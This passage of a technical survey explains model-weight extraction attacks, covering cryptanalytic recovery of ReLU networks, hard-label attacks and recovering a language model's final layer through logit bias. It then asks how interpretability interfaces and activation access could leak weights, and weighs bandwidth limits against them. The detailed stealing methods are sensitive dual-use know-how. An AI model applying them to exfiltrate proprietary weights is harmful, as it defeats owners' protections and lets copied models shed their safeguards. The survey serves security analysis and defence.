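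More queries would find some of the missing weights but not all. If every critical point of a neuron lies where a certain neuron in the previous layer is off, the caller learns nothing about the weight between them, though that weight may affect the output on inputs where both are on. The digit classifier had eight such weights. When the researchers attacked its layers separately, doubling the number of critical points raised the share of inputs covered only from 74.1 to 74.8 percent.

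On a digit classifier with 16 neurons per layer, the full attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 signatures, all imprecise. When given perfect copies of the earlier layers, the same method recovered at least 93 percent of the relevant weights in every layer. The main obstacle was therefore accumulated rounding errors, even though the network returned its outputs in 64-bit precision.

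### When the network returns only a label

Many interfaces return only the predicted class. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that these labels alone can be enough to recover very small networks. The networks in the paper have a single output $f(x)$, and the label indicates only whether $f(x)$ is positive.

The caller searches for the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs where $f(x)=0$. Where no neuron switches, $f$ is linear and its boundary is flat. When both hidden neurons of the small network are on, the output is $x_1-11x_2+13$. By finding the line where this equals zero, the caller learns that the coefficients are in the ratio $1:-11:13$. The labels don't reveal the overall scale, because doubling the output never changes its sign, so the copy can match the original only up to a positive factor.

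Each combination of active neurons has its own formula, and Chen and colleagues prove that $n+1$ well-chosen combinations reveal all the weights of a network with $n$ hidden neurons. These must include, for each neuron, a combination in which it is the only active one in its layer. The caller can't choose or see the combination, so the attack collects enough boundary points that all the necessary combinations are likely to appear. It then tries the possible assignments of points to combinations and discards the resulting copies of the network that don't fit.

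Some later papers describe only the running time of this attack as exponential. The analysis by Chen and colleagues themselves gives exponential growth for both the queries and the running time. With $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden layers, they are roughly proportional to

$$d\cdot2^n\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\cdot2^{\,n^2+n+k}$$

respectively. The running time becomes prohibitive first. For one hidden layer, the second formula gives about 8 million for four neurons and about $10^{34}$ for ten, while the factor $2^n$ in the number of queries rises only from 16 to 1,024.

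The largest network they attacked had 100,489 parameters, but only because it had 25,120 inputs feeding four hidden neurons, the most hidden neurons in any of their tests. Recovering it took about 107 million queries, and the largest error in any parameter was about one in ten million. The networks they trained on real images, to distinguish pairs such as the digits 0 and 1, had two hidden neurons each.

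The necessary combinations may also never occur on the decision boundary. When only the first neuron of the small network is on, the output is $2z_1+1$, which is always positive, so the boundary never enters that region. The second neuron is on everywhere along the boundary. Removing its ReLU would change the output on some inputs but never the label, so a caller who sees only labels couldn't tell that the ReLU is there.

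### Neurons that almost never switch off

In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues claimed that their hard-label attack runs in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) describe how the attack works and dispute that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*

The attack follows the decision boundary in a straight line until the boundary bends, which happens where a neuron switches. With three inputs, the decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet along lines, and each line lies on the boundary of the neuron that switched there. Many planes contain any one line, but two lines from different bends caused by the same neuron determine the plane, and with it the neuron's signature. With $d$ inputs, each bend has $d-2$ dimensions and the neuron's boundary within a layer has $d-1$, so the same reasoning applies. For deeper layers, the caller uses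 the weights already recovered to calculate how the bends appear inside the network.

The disputed step is finding the bends, since the attack needs at least two for every neuron and the polynomial bound assumes that a polynomial number of queries will find them. Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons in each hidden layer to recognise digits and items of clothing, then counted how often each neuron was active on random inputs. For the neurons that switched least in each layer, the probability of being in the rarer state fell roughly exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends and found that the number belonging to each neuron was proportional to how often it switched, so a neuron that switches a thousand times less often than another will take about a thousand times as many queries to find.

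Neurons that are almost always off do little harm, because a copy can leave them out. Neurons that are almost always on, which Ito and colleagues call *persistent*, do affect the next layer. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $2h_1+3h_2+h_3$, and $h_3$ comes from a persistent neuron that the caller has missed. If $h_3$ tends to rise by half as much as $h_1$, the caller will attribute its effect to $h_1$ and estimate the other two weights as roughly $(2.5,3)$ instead of $(2,3)$. More data won't correct this, because $h_3$ is still missing from the estimate. Ito and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the signature's direction. When they left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and estimated the weights of the tenth, the error shrank at first as they used more bends but then levelled off close to the bound. The error was smaller in wider networks, but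 a caller can't choose the width.

Earlier papers treated persistent neurons as rare or harmless. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their trained network. Liu and colleagues argue that a neuron that is always on acts as a fixed linear map, so recovering the final layer absorbs it. Ito and colleagues reply that this doesn't help before the attack reaches the final layer, because the next layer's equations are already missing a term.

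The evidence against a polynomial bound for all networks is strong, but it is weaker for any particular network. The exponential trend was measured on 20-layer networks trained in one way and tested on normally distributed inputs. A caller who searched more cleverly might find rare switches sooner, and a network with only a few layers may have no persistent neurons.

Ito and colleagues also propose a workaround they call cross-layer extraction. It infers what the persistent neurons contribute from bends caused by neurons in the next layer, which are easier to find. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the persistent neurons stay on and the dead ones stay off, but it may differ on the rare inputs where any of them switch.

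### Other activation functions, lower precision and outside help

All these attacks look for kinks, so they depend on the activation function. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other functions made of straight pieces, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The PReLU is a leaky ReLU whose constant $a$ is set by training, which gives the caller one more unknown to find. But it removes two difficulties. Inactive neurons no longer block the movement of the input, as long as $a$ isn't zero. The sign also stops mattering if each neuron has its own constant, because

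$$\mathrm{PReLU}_a(z)=-a\,\mathrm{PReLU}_{1/a}(-z)$$

for any positive $a$. With $a=0.25$ and $z=4$, both sides equal 4, and with $z=-4$ both equal −1. A copy with the wrong sign can therefore compensate with a different constant and outgoing weight.

The methods in this section rely on kinks in the activation function, so they don't apply to networks that use smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a sigmoid network determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial symmetries, but his theorem doesn't provide a practical way to recover them.

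Attacks also usually assume that the attacker knows the architecture and sees very precise outputs. One 2026 attack works without knowing the architecture, but the need for precision is harder to remove. Rounding errors caused problems for the attack by Liu and colleagues even at 64 bits, so the 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic that most networks use would probably stop it several layers earlier.

Some recent results don't rely on outputs alone. *Extraction meets Distillation*, a paper from October 2026, describes its results as "assisted" because some stages of its method use hidden activations, gradients or the true weights. Such an experiment, like the sign test on the CIFAR-10 network, can show that one stage works when the others have succeeded, but not that a caller with output-only access could complete them all.

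### The last layer of a language model

Language models are far larger than the other networks in this section, but their final projection layer is easier to recover than a layer of a ReLU network. It computes the logits as $y=Wh$, where the hidden vector $h$ has $d$ entries and $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logits can therefore vary in only $d$ independent directions, and $d$ is usually a few thousand at most, whereas a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

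Suppose that a model has four tokens and a hidden vector with two entries, and that three prompts give the logits

$$(3,1,4,5),\qquad(1,2,3,0),\qquad(2,-1,1,5).$$

The third vector is the first minus the second. Every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two, so the caller can infer that $d$ is 2 without knowing anything else about the model. For a real model, the caller collects more than $d$ logit vectors and computes the singular values of the matrix they form. About $d$ of the singular values are large, and the rest are close to zero.

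The caller can also recover $W$ from the same vectors, up to an unknown $d\times d$ matrix. Any $d$ linearly independent logit vectors form the columns of a matrix $WG$, where the columns of $G$ are the corresponding hidden vectors. The caller can't separate $W$ from $G$, because replacing $W$ with $WG$ and $h$ with $G^{-1}h$ leaves every logit unchanged. The caller needs to see only the layer's output, because that output is much longer than the input and so always lies in a $d$-dimensional subspace that the caller can identify.

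*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* applied this to commercial models in 2024. OpenAI's interface didn't return all the logits, but it did return the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let callers add a bias to the logit of any token they chose. A large enough bias $B$ pushes any token $i$ into the top five. Comparing it with an unbiased reference token then gives the difference between their original logits:

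$$y_i-y_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log p_i-\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}-B.$$

If the bias is 20 and the log probabilities are −0.05 and −3.05, the logit difference without the bias is −0.05 − (−3.05) − 20 = −17. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives a full vector of differences, which has the same low-dimensional structure as the logits.

The researchers recovered the final matrices of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 and found that their hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but didn't publish it, and estimated that recovering its whole final matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. The version of the attack that takes fewer queries needs biases and log probabilities together, so providers can block it by not letting callers combine them. A caller with only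 biases can still search for the bias at which one token overtakes another, but that takes many more queries.

Recovering earlier layers is a different kind of problem. Once the caller has $WG$, the logits for any prompt reveal the last hidden vector in the form $G^{-1}h$. This is effectively the output of the last block, but the block's input remains hidden, so the caller has no linear system to solve. The 2024 paper reports no obvious way to get past the non-linear functions. The caller also can't look for kinks in most recent language models, because their activation functions are smooth. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list transformers among the open problems for their method, along with text inputs, which the caller can't change by tiny amounts.

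The 2026 theorems on attention don't close this gap, because they assume a caller who can submit arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. The final matrix therefore seems to be the only layer of a commercial language model that anyone has publicly recovered from outputs alone.

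## How do the costs compare, and which features of an interface decide them?

Recovering a network's weights can take a few hundred queries or hundreds of millions. The table compares the kinds of access. Here $c$ is the number of logits, and $d$ is the number of entries in a language model's last hidden vector.

| Access | What the caller sees | What the caller solves | Queries needed | Demonstration | What limits accuracy |
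|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | inputs and outputs of linear layers | one linear system per layer | widest layer plus one, shared by all layers | Li and colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, with shuffled activations | activations that vary too little; rounding |
| Read and write | outputs of layers whose inputs the caller sets | the same systems, with well-spread inputs | widest layer plus one, or the sum over layers if each query allows one overwrite | Saini and colleagues on a simulated LLaMA-3 8B system with reordered weights | rounding of the readings |
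| Write, with logits | logits | linear systems, working back from the logits | $1/c$ per parameter | Lehmkuhl and colleagues on networks up to ten layers deep | precision lost in the later layers |
| Write, with labels | winning class | each activation by repeated halving, then linear systems | about 46 per parameter | Chen and Fan on ResNet-18 | disturbances that leave a tie almost intact |
| Output only, ReLU network | raw output | kinks, then signatures and signs | 24 to 312 per weight in 2020, far more in deeper networks | Carlini and colleagues on 100,480 weights | rounding errors that grow with depth |
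| Output only, ReLU network | winning class | bends in the decision boundary | exponential in the 2024 attack; a later polynomial claim is disputed | Chen, Dong and colleagues on up to four hidden neurons | neurons that rarely switch |
| Output only, language model | logits, or log probabilities with adjustable biases | the final matrix, up to an unknown $d\times d$ matrix | enough for slightly more than $d$ logit vectors | the 2024 attack on OpenAI's Ada and Babbage | precision of the returned probabilities |

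The rows describe networks of very different sizes and depths, so they don't isolate the effect of access.

### One network under three kinds of access

A fairer comparison uses the largest network that Carlini and colleagues recovered in 2020, a digit classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. It has 100,480 weights and 129 biases.

| What the caller can do | Queries | Numbers returned | Basis |
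|---|---|---|---|
| Read activations | 785 | 101,265 | arithmetic |
| Write activations and see the output | 100,609 | 100,609 | arithmetic |
| See only the output | about 2,970,000 | about 2,970,000 | experiment |

The first row follows from the $n+1$ rule, with each query returning 128 pre-activations and the output. The second row assumes one query per parameter, which is the rate for a network with a single output.

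The output-only attack takes about 3,800 times as many queries as reading the activations. But each reading query returns 129 numbers instead of one, so the output-only attack uses only about 29 times as many numbers. It uses its data less efficiently because it spends many queries locating kinks and measuring slopes, while every number in the linear system is used directly to find a weight.

A caller who writes activations and sees one output needs 128 times as many queries as one who reads activations, but both receive almost the same amount of data, about one number per parameter.

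The type of output can matter more than write access. At the rate Chen and Fan measured on ResNet-18, recovering this small classifier from labels with write access would take about 4.6 million queries, more than the output-only attack needed with raw outputs. The rate might differ on such a small network. Write access helps more in deep networks, where output-only attacks perform poorly.

Depth also widens the gap between reading activations and seeing only outputs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues used about 930 million queries on their CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers, and still missed some weights. Its widest layer has 3,072 inputs, so a caller who could read the activations would need about 3,073 queries, or about 300,000 times fewer. This figure is again calculated, and it assumes that the chosen inputs activate every neuron that matters.

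### Few queries can return a lot of data

A matrix with $n$ inputs and $p$ outputs contains $np$ weights. Finding them takes about $n$ queries, each returning $p$ numbers, so the outputs alone amount to about $np$ numbers. The example uses only 785 queries, but they return slightly more data than the network contains.

A similar limit applies to every method, because the responses must distinguish the true weights from all others the caller considers possible. If the weights cannot be compressed below $B$ bits and the caller knows nothing about them in advance, the responses must carry at least about $B$ bits in total.

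In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) distinguish five kinds of output: a label, a label with its probability, the top few probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw logits. They note that a label from $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2K$ bits, or about ten for 1,000 classes. This limits what one response can reveal, but it doesn't show how many responses a practical attack needs. Chen and Fan's attack, for instance, gets at most one useful bit from each label. ResNet-18's parameters take up 22 MB at about 15 bits per weight, and the labels needed to recover them take up 67 MB at one bit each, about three times the 22 MB minimum.

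The difference between the number of queries and the amount of data returned is largest for language models. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 140 GB of weights. The model is dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters, and its widest layer has 28,672 inputs. If the weights can't be compressed, recovering all of them takes at least 140 GB of responses. But if the interface returns activations at every position, four requests of 8,192 tokens, about 130 kilobytes of text in total, supply 32,768 positions, more than the 28,673 that the widest layer needs.

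The caller would probably have to download more than 140 GB, because solving for a layer's weights requires its inputs as well as its outputs. Suppose the widest layer has 28,672 inputs, 8,192 outputs and no bias. Its matrix takes up 0.47 GB, as do its outputs at the 28,672 positions needed to solve for it, but the inputs at those positions take up another 1.64 GB. A caller with write access already knows the inputs and only has to download the outputs. A caller with read access can sometimes calculate the inputs from layers already recovered instead of downloading them.

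The price of a request may not reflect how many activations it returns. Li and colleagues point out that commercial services usually charge by the token, so a caller can pay for a one-word answer and still receive activations from every layer.

### What should a limit count?

A limit on requests would have to be below four to rule out the example above. A limit on tokens works better, but the right limit depends on how many vectors the interface returns for each token. The most direct measure is how much data derived from the activations leaves the server, compared with the size of the weights.

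*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes such a limit for closed models. Providers would restrict outgoing bandwidth so tightly that stealing a very large model would take the combined allowance of all users for many months or years, so a vigilant provider could notice the attempt. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a limit of 384 MB a day across all users would make downloading 140 GB take a year. Each day, researchers could still download about 23,000 vectors of 8,192 entries, or tens of millions of single scores. Ordinary text wouldn't need to count towards the limit, because it takes only a few bytes per token.

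The limit must apply to all users together, since they could pool their data. If each of 100 users could download 384 MB a day, they would have 140 GB in less than four days.

An attacker may also need less data than the full weights file, because they might accept a less precise copy. At four bits per weight, the same model is 35 GB, which would take three months under this limit instead of a year. The smaller size helps only if the attacker can have the server reduce the data before returning it, or can use less precise readings without losing too much accuracy.

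A public base model can reduce the amount of data the caller needs much further. Companies often fine-tune a public model by adding a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix. The caller can subtract the public matrix's output for the same input, which leaves only the effect of the fine-tuning. If the added matrix has 8,192 inputs, 8,192 outputs and rank 16, all these differences lie in a 16-dimensional space. Once the caller has 16 complete vectors that span this space, 16 suitable entries determine each further vector. The caller still needs 8,192 queries, but only about 262,000 returned numbers in total instead of 67 million. So if the interface lets callers select entries, a limit on returned numbers based on the full matrix would be 256 times too high.

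An attacker may also want only one layer. If the attacker could write that layer's inputs, one day's allowance of 384 MB would cover most of the 0.47 GB matrix in the earlier example. The owner could set a separate limit for each layer, though a single layer is far less useful than a working copy of the model. Any limit is easier to enforce if the interface returns little data.

### Which vectors come back

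The most important design choice is whether the caller can see both the input and the output of a linear layer. If the interface shows only the output, the caller can set up a linear system for that layer only by calculating or setting the input. Otherwise, the equations are non-linear and much harder to solve.

Two permissions that are each fairly safe alone can together reveal both the input and the output of a layer. For example, *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that adds access to activations to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. One component captures the vectors that leave selected blocks, and another captures the query and key vectors inside attention. This creates no risk for the people running the tool, who normally have the weights already. But if an owner offered both components to outsiders, a caller could take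 the output of one block, which is the input to the next, combine it with the next block's query and key vectors, and solve for the matrices that produced them. Two users with one permission each could do the same by submitting the same prompts and sharing the results. An owner should therefore check what all the permissions reveal together.

Gradients can also reveal both sides. If a layer computes $y=Wx+b$ and $L$ is any quantity calculated from the network's output, then

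$$\nabla_xL=W^\top\nabla_yL.$$

A caller who sees the gradients with respect to a layer's input $x$ and output $y$ gets a linear equation for $W$ without seeing $x$ or $y$. Recovering $W$ takes as many independent gradient pairs as the layer has outputs, so the matrix with 28,672 inputs and 8,192 outputs would need 8,192 gradient pairs instead of 28,672 input-output pairs. But each gradient pair supplies 28,672 equations instead of 8,192, so the minimum amount of data is the same.

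Many uses of activations don't require the caller to see any vectors. One application that Ko and colleagues include detects prompt injection, in which text from a user or document is meant to override the model's instructions. It uses the attention of 41 selected heads to compute a single score for each prompt, and returns only that score. Other applications return the probability that an answer is false or that an agent is about to take a risky action. Returning one score instead of the activations reduces the data from thousands of numbers to one.

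How much a score reveals also depends on who chooses it. Suppose the server returns $u\cdot y$ for a layer's output $y$ and a fixed vector $u$. Even if the caller can see the layer's input, the score satisfies

$$u\cdot y=(W^\top u)\cdot x+u\cdot b.$$

This equation has only $n+1$ unknowns, and once the caller has found them, further scores add no information about $W$. If the caller can choose $u$, they can set it to each unit vector in turn and read every entry of $y$. An interface that evaluates any linear probe a user submits therefore gives the same access as one that returns the vectors, but more slowly.

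Averages can also reveal more than they seem to. Ko and colleagues' tool can return captured vectors unchanged or reduce them to a mean or a norm. The average of one vector's entries is a fixed score, with $u$ giving every entry equal weight. But an average over positions preserves the linear system, because

$$\bar y=W\bar x+b.$$

If the interface shows a layer's average input and average output, each request still gives one complete input-output pair. Separate positions would give more pairs per request, but the caller can make up the difference by sending more requests.

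The length of $y$ is harder to use. Its square is a quadratic function of $x$ that depends on $W^\top W$, $W^\top b$ and the length of $b$. Rotating the layer's outputs changes $W$ and $b$ but none of these three quantities, so the caller can at best find $W$ and $b$ up to an unknown rotation. Finding them this way for a layer of width 8,192 would take about 34 million requests, even if the caller could choose every input.

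The number of requests also depends on how many token positions each one returns. In Ko and colleagues' example configuration, the tool keeps query vectors for the last token only. With that restriction, recovering the hypothetical model's widest layer would take 28,673 requests instead of four. The number of requests would then be a better measure of the data returned, but a caller who sent ten short requests per second would still finish in about 48 minutes.

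### What the caller can change

Write access can range from replacing whole vectors to choosing from a list of approved edits. What matters most is how precisely the caller can target an edit. Researchers often use *ablation*, which sets part of an activation to zero to see what that part contributes. If the caller can ablate a single entry $x_j$ and read the layer's output, the output changes by

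$$-x_jW_{:,j}.$$

Ablating a single input entry $x_j$ changes $Wx$ by a multiple of one column of $W$. This gives the caller the column's direction, and also its scale if the caller knows $x_j$. Ablating one entry at a time therefore reveals almost as much as setting the input to unit vectors. Ablating a whole attention head reveals only that head's total contribution.

The same distinction applies to *patching*, which copies an activation from one prompt into the run of another. Copying whole vectors produces only inputs the network could already have received, so the caller gains few new directions, but copying one entry at a time again isolates the columns of the weight matrix.

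Shifting an activation can be equivalent to replacing it. *Activation steering* adds a chosen vector $v$, multiplied by a coefficient $t$, to the token vector. If RMSNorm comes next, a large $t$ gives

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x+tv)\approx\gamma\odot\frac{\sqrt d\,v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\gamma$ is the gain and $d$ is the number of entries in the token vector. The original $x$ has almost disappeared, and the caller has set the next layer's input without seeing it. If $tv$ is 1,000 times as long as $x$, the direction is off by at most about 0.001 radians.

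Ko and colleagues' tool lets the operator set the steering vector and its coefficient separately for each request. Opening these settings to outsiders would give them almost unlimited write access to the model's activations. A safer interface would offer $k$ fixed steering vectors and cap the coefficient. Callers could still study how those vectors change the model's behaviour, but they could push an activation in only $k$ directions.

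These restrictions matter most if the caller can read the edited layer's output. They matter less if the interface returns only a label or a short text, because each edit then gives the caller little data.

### Where the caller's code runs

Some experiments need more flexibility than a fixed menu allows, so the interface may accept code. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to run it. Garçon, an internal research system at Anthropic, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to the model. If such code runs in the same process as the weights, it can copy them without any linear algebra. Petals spreads a model over volunteers' computers and runs the researcher's code on the researcher's own machine. To change an activation, the researcher downloads a vector, edits it and sends it back, and so has both read and write access to activations.

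The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) takes a third approach. Researchers use this shared service to run experiments written with NNsight, an extension of the PyTorch library. NNsight turns their code into a graph of operations, which the service executes alongside the model. The service accepts only operations on an approved list and blocks direct access to the parameters.

These rules exist to stop one user's experiment from interfering with another's. They don't keep the weights secret, because users can read and replace the inputs and outputs of every module and compute gradients, which lets them set up a linear system for any layer. This does no harm, since NDIF serves models whose weights anyone can already download. The service is useful because few researchers have the hardware to run the largest ones. A model with 530 billion parameters, for example, needs about a terabyte of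 GPU memory.

Running code on the server can reduce the amount of data an experiment returns. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example in which a researcher sets three entries of a hidden vector in Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie". Their code downloads scores for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens at every position, then finds the highest one on the researcher's machine. The server could do that last step and return a single token. A caller would use the same kind of edit to read the columns of a weight matrix.

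Returning less data also makes experiments faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NDIF and Petals over a connection of about 60 MB per second. They found that NDIF was much faster when an experiment changed activations, because it returned only the final measurements. If the interface didn't limit transfers to a lower speed, the same connection could carry 140 GB in about 39 minutes.

But running code on the server can also help an attacker, who could solve the linear systems there, compress the recovered weights and download only the result. Leaving matrix inversion off the list of approved operations wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a program can solve a linear system with repeated multiplication and addition. A limit on outgoing data still applies, but the attacker can use all of it for compressed weights instead of activations.

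The same problem affects probes that users train on the server. A linear probe for a vector of 8,192 entries has 8,192 weights, and the user's choice of training labels influences all of them. By training enough probes with carefully chosen labels, the user could work out the activations. The probes therefore need to count towards the limit, even though the user never downloads an activation.

Bau argues that a service like NDIF could eventually host closed models, with contracts and technical limits to protect the weights. He expects users could do all their legitimate work with very small downloads. The three-entry example supports this for simple experiments, but neither Bau nor Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested it on a closed model or against someone trying to recover weights.

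### What outside researchers need

Researchers need different kinds of access to a model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. They divided access into five categories: sampling the model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and obtaining information about it, such as its training data.

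Much of the access they recommend doesn't give an attacker the linear equations needed to solve for each layer's weights. Their proposed research interface would provide logits, fine-tuning, stable versions, related models of different sizes and more information about each model, none of which requires the owner to return activations. Full logits do reveal the final weight matrix, as the attack on OpenAI's models showed the following year, but not the layers before it.

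Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network produces its outputs, needs much more access. Researchers often have to inspect and change activations. None of the 25 interpretability papers in the review relied only on a commercial interface. Fourteen used internal access to the model, nine used openly published models, and two used a combination. One interviewee said that with current methods, "you'd need everything". Some projects also inspect the parameters, so the owner has already handed over the weights.

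Bucknall and Trager identify some work that doesn't require raw values. Researchers can train a probe without seeing the activations, or remove part of a model without knowing what values it contained. One interviewee thought that researchers could also trace which parts of a model affect an answer without seeing exact numbers, but another warned that even an interface that hid them would disclose much of the architecture, including the number and size of the layers.

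The potential benefit is better evaluation. The researchers hoped interpretability could detect deception or untruthfulness without huge numbers of test prompts, but in 2023 they considered the methods too immature for confident claims about safety. By 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered access to a model's internals useful for finding dangerous capabilities, but most outside evaluators still had only black-box access.

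A leak is dangerous for the owner because it is permanent. Bau points to the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer published the weights and then had no practical way to stop people using copies to make sexual images of children. An owner can withdraw access to an interface, but that no longer helps once a user has recovered the weights. The user can also remove any safeguards that the owner applied outside the model.

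Bucknall and Trager suggest giving the most sensitive access only to trusted researchers who sign confidentiality agreements, and limiting it to what each project needs. An independent board could decide who qualifies. This would deter misuse, but an attacker could still take over a trusted researcher's account, so a data limit remains useful.

A proposal from the organisation OpenMined would avoid sending activations to researchers at all. Researchers would write their code using mock parts of the system, and the owner would then run it on the real one. The owner could inspect both the code and the results before releasing anything. This suits evaluations that researchers can specify in advance better than exploratory work, where they often need to examine the activations before they know what to measure.
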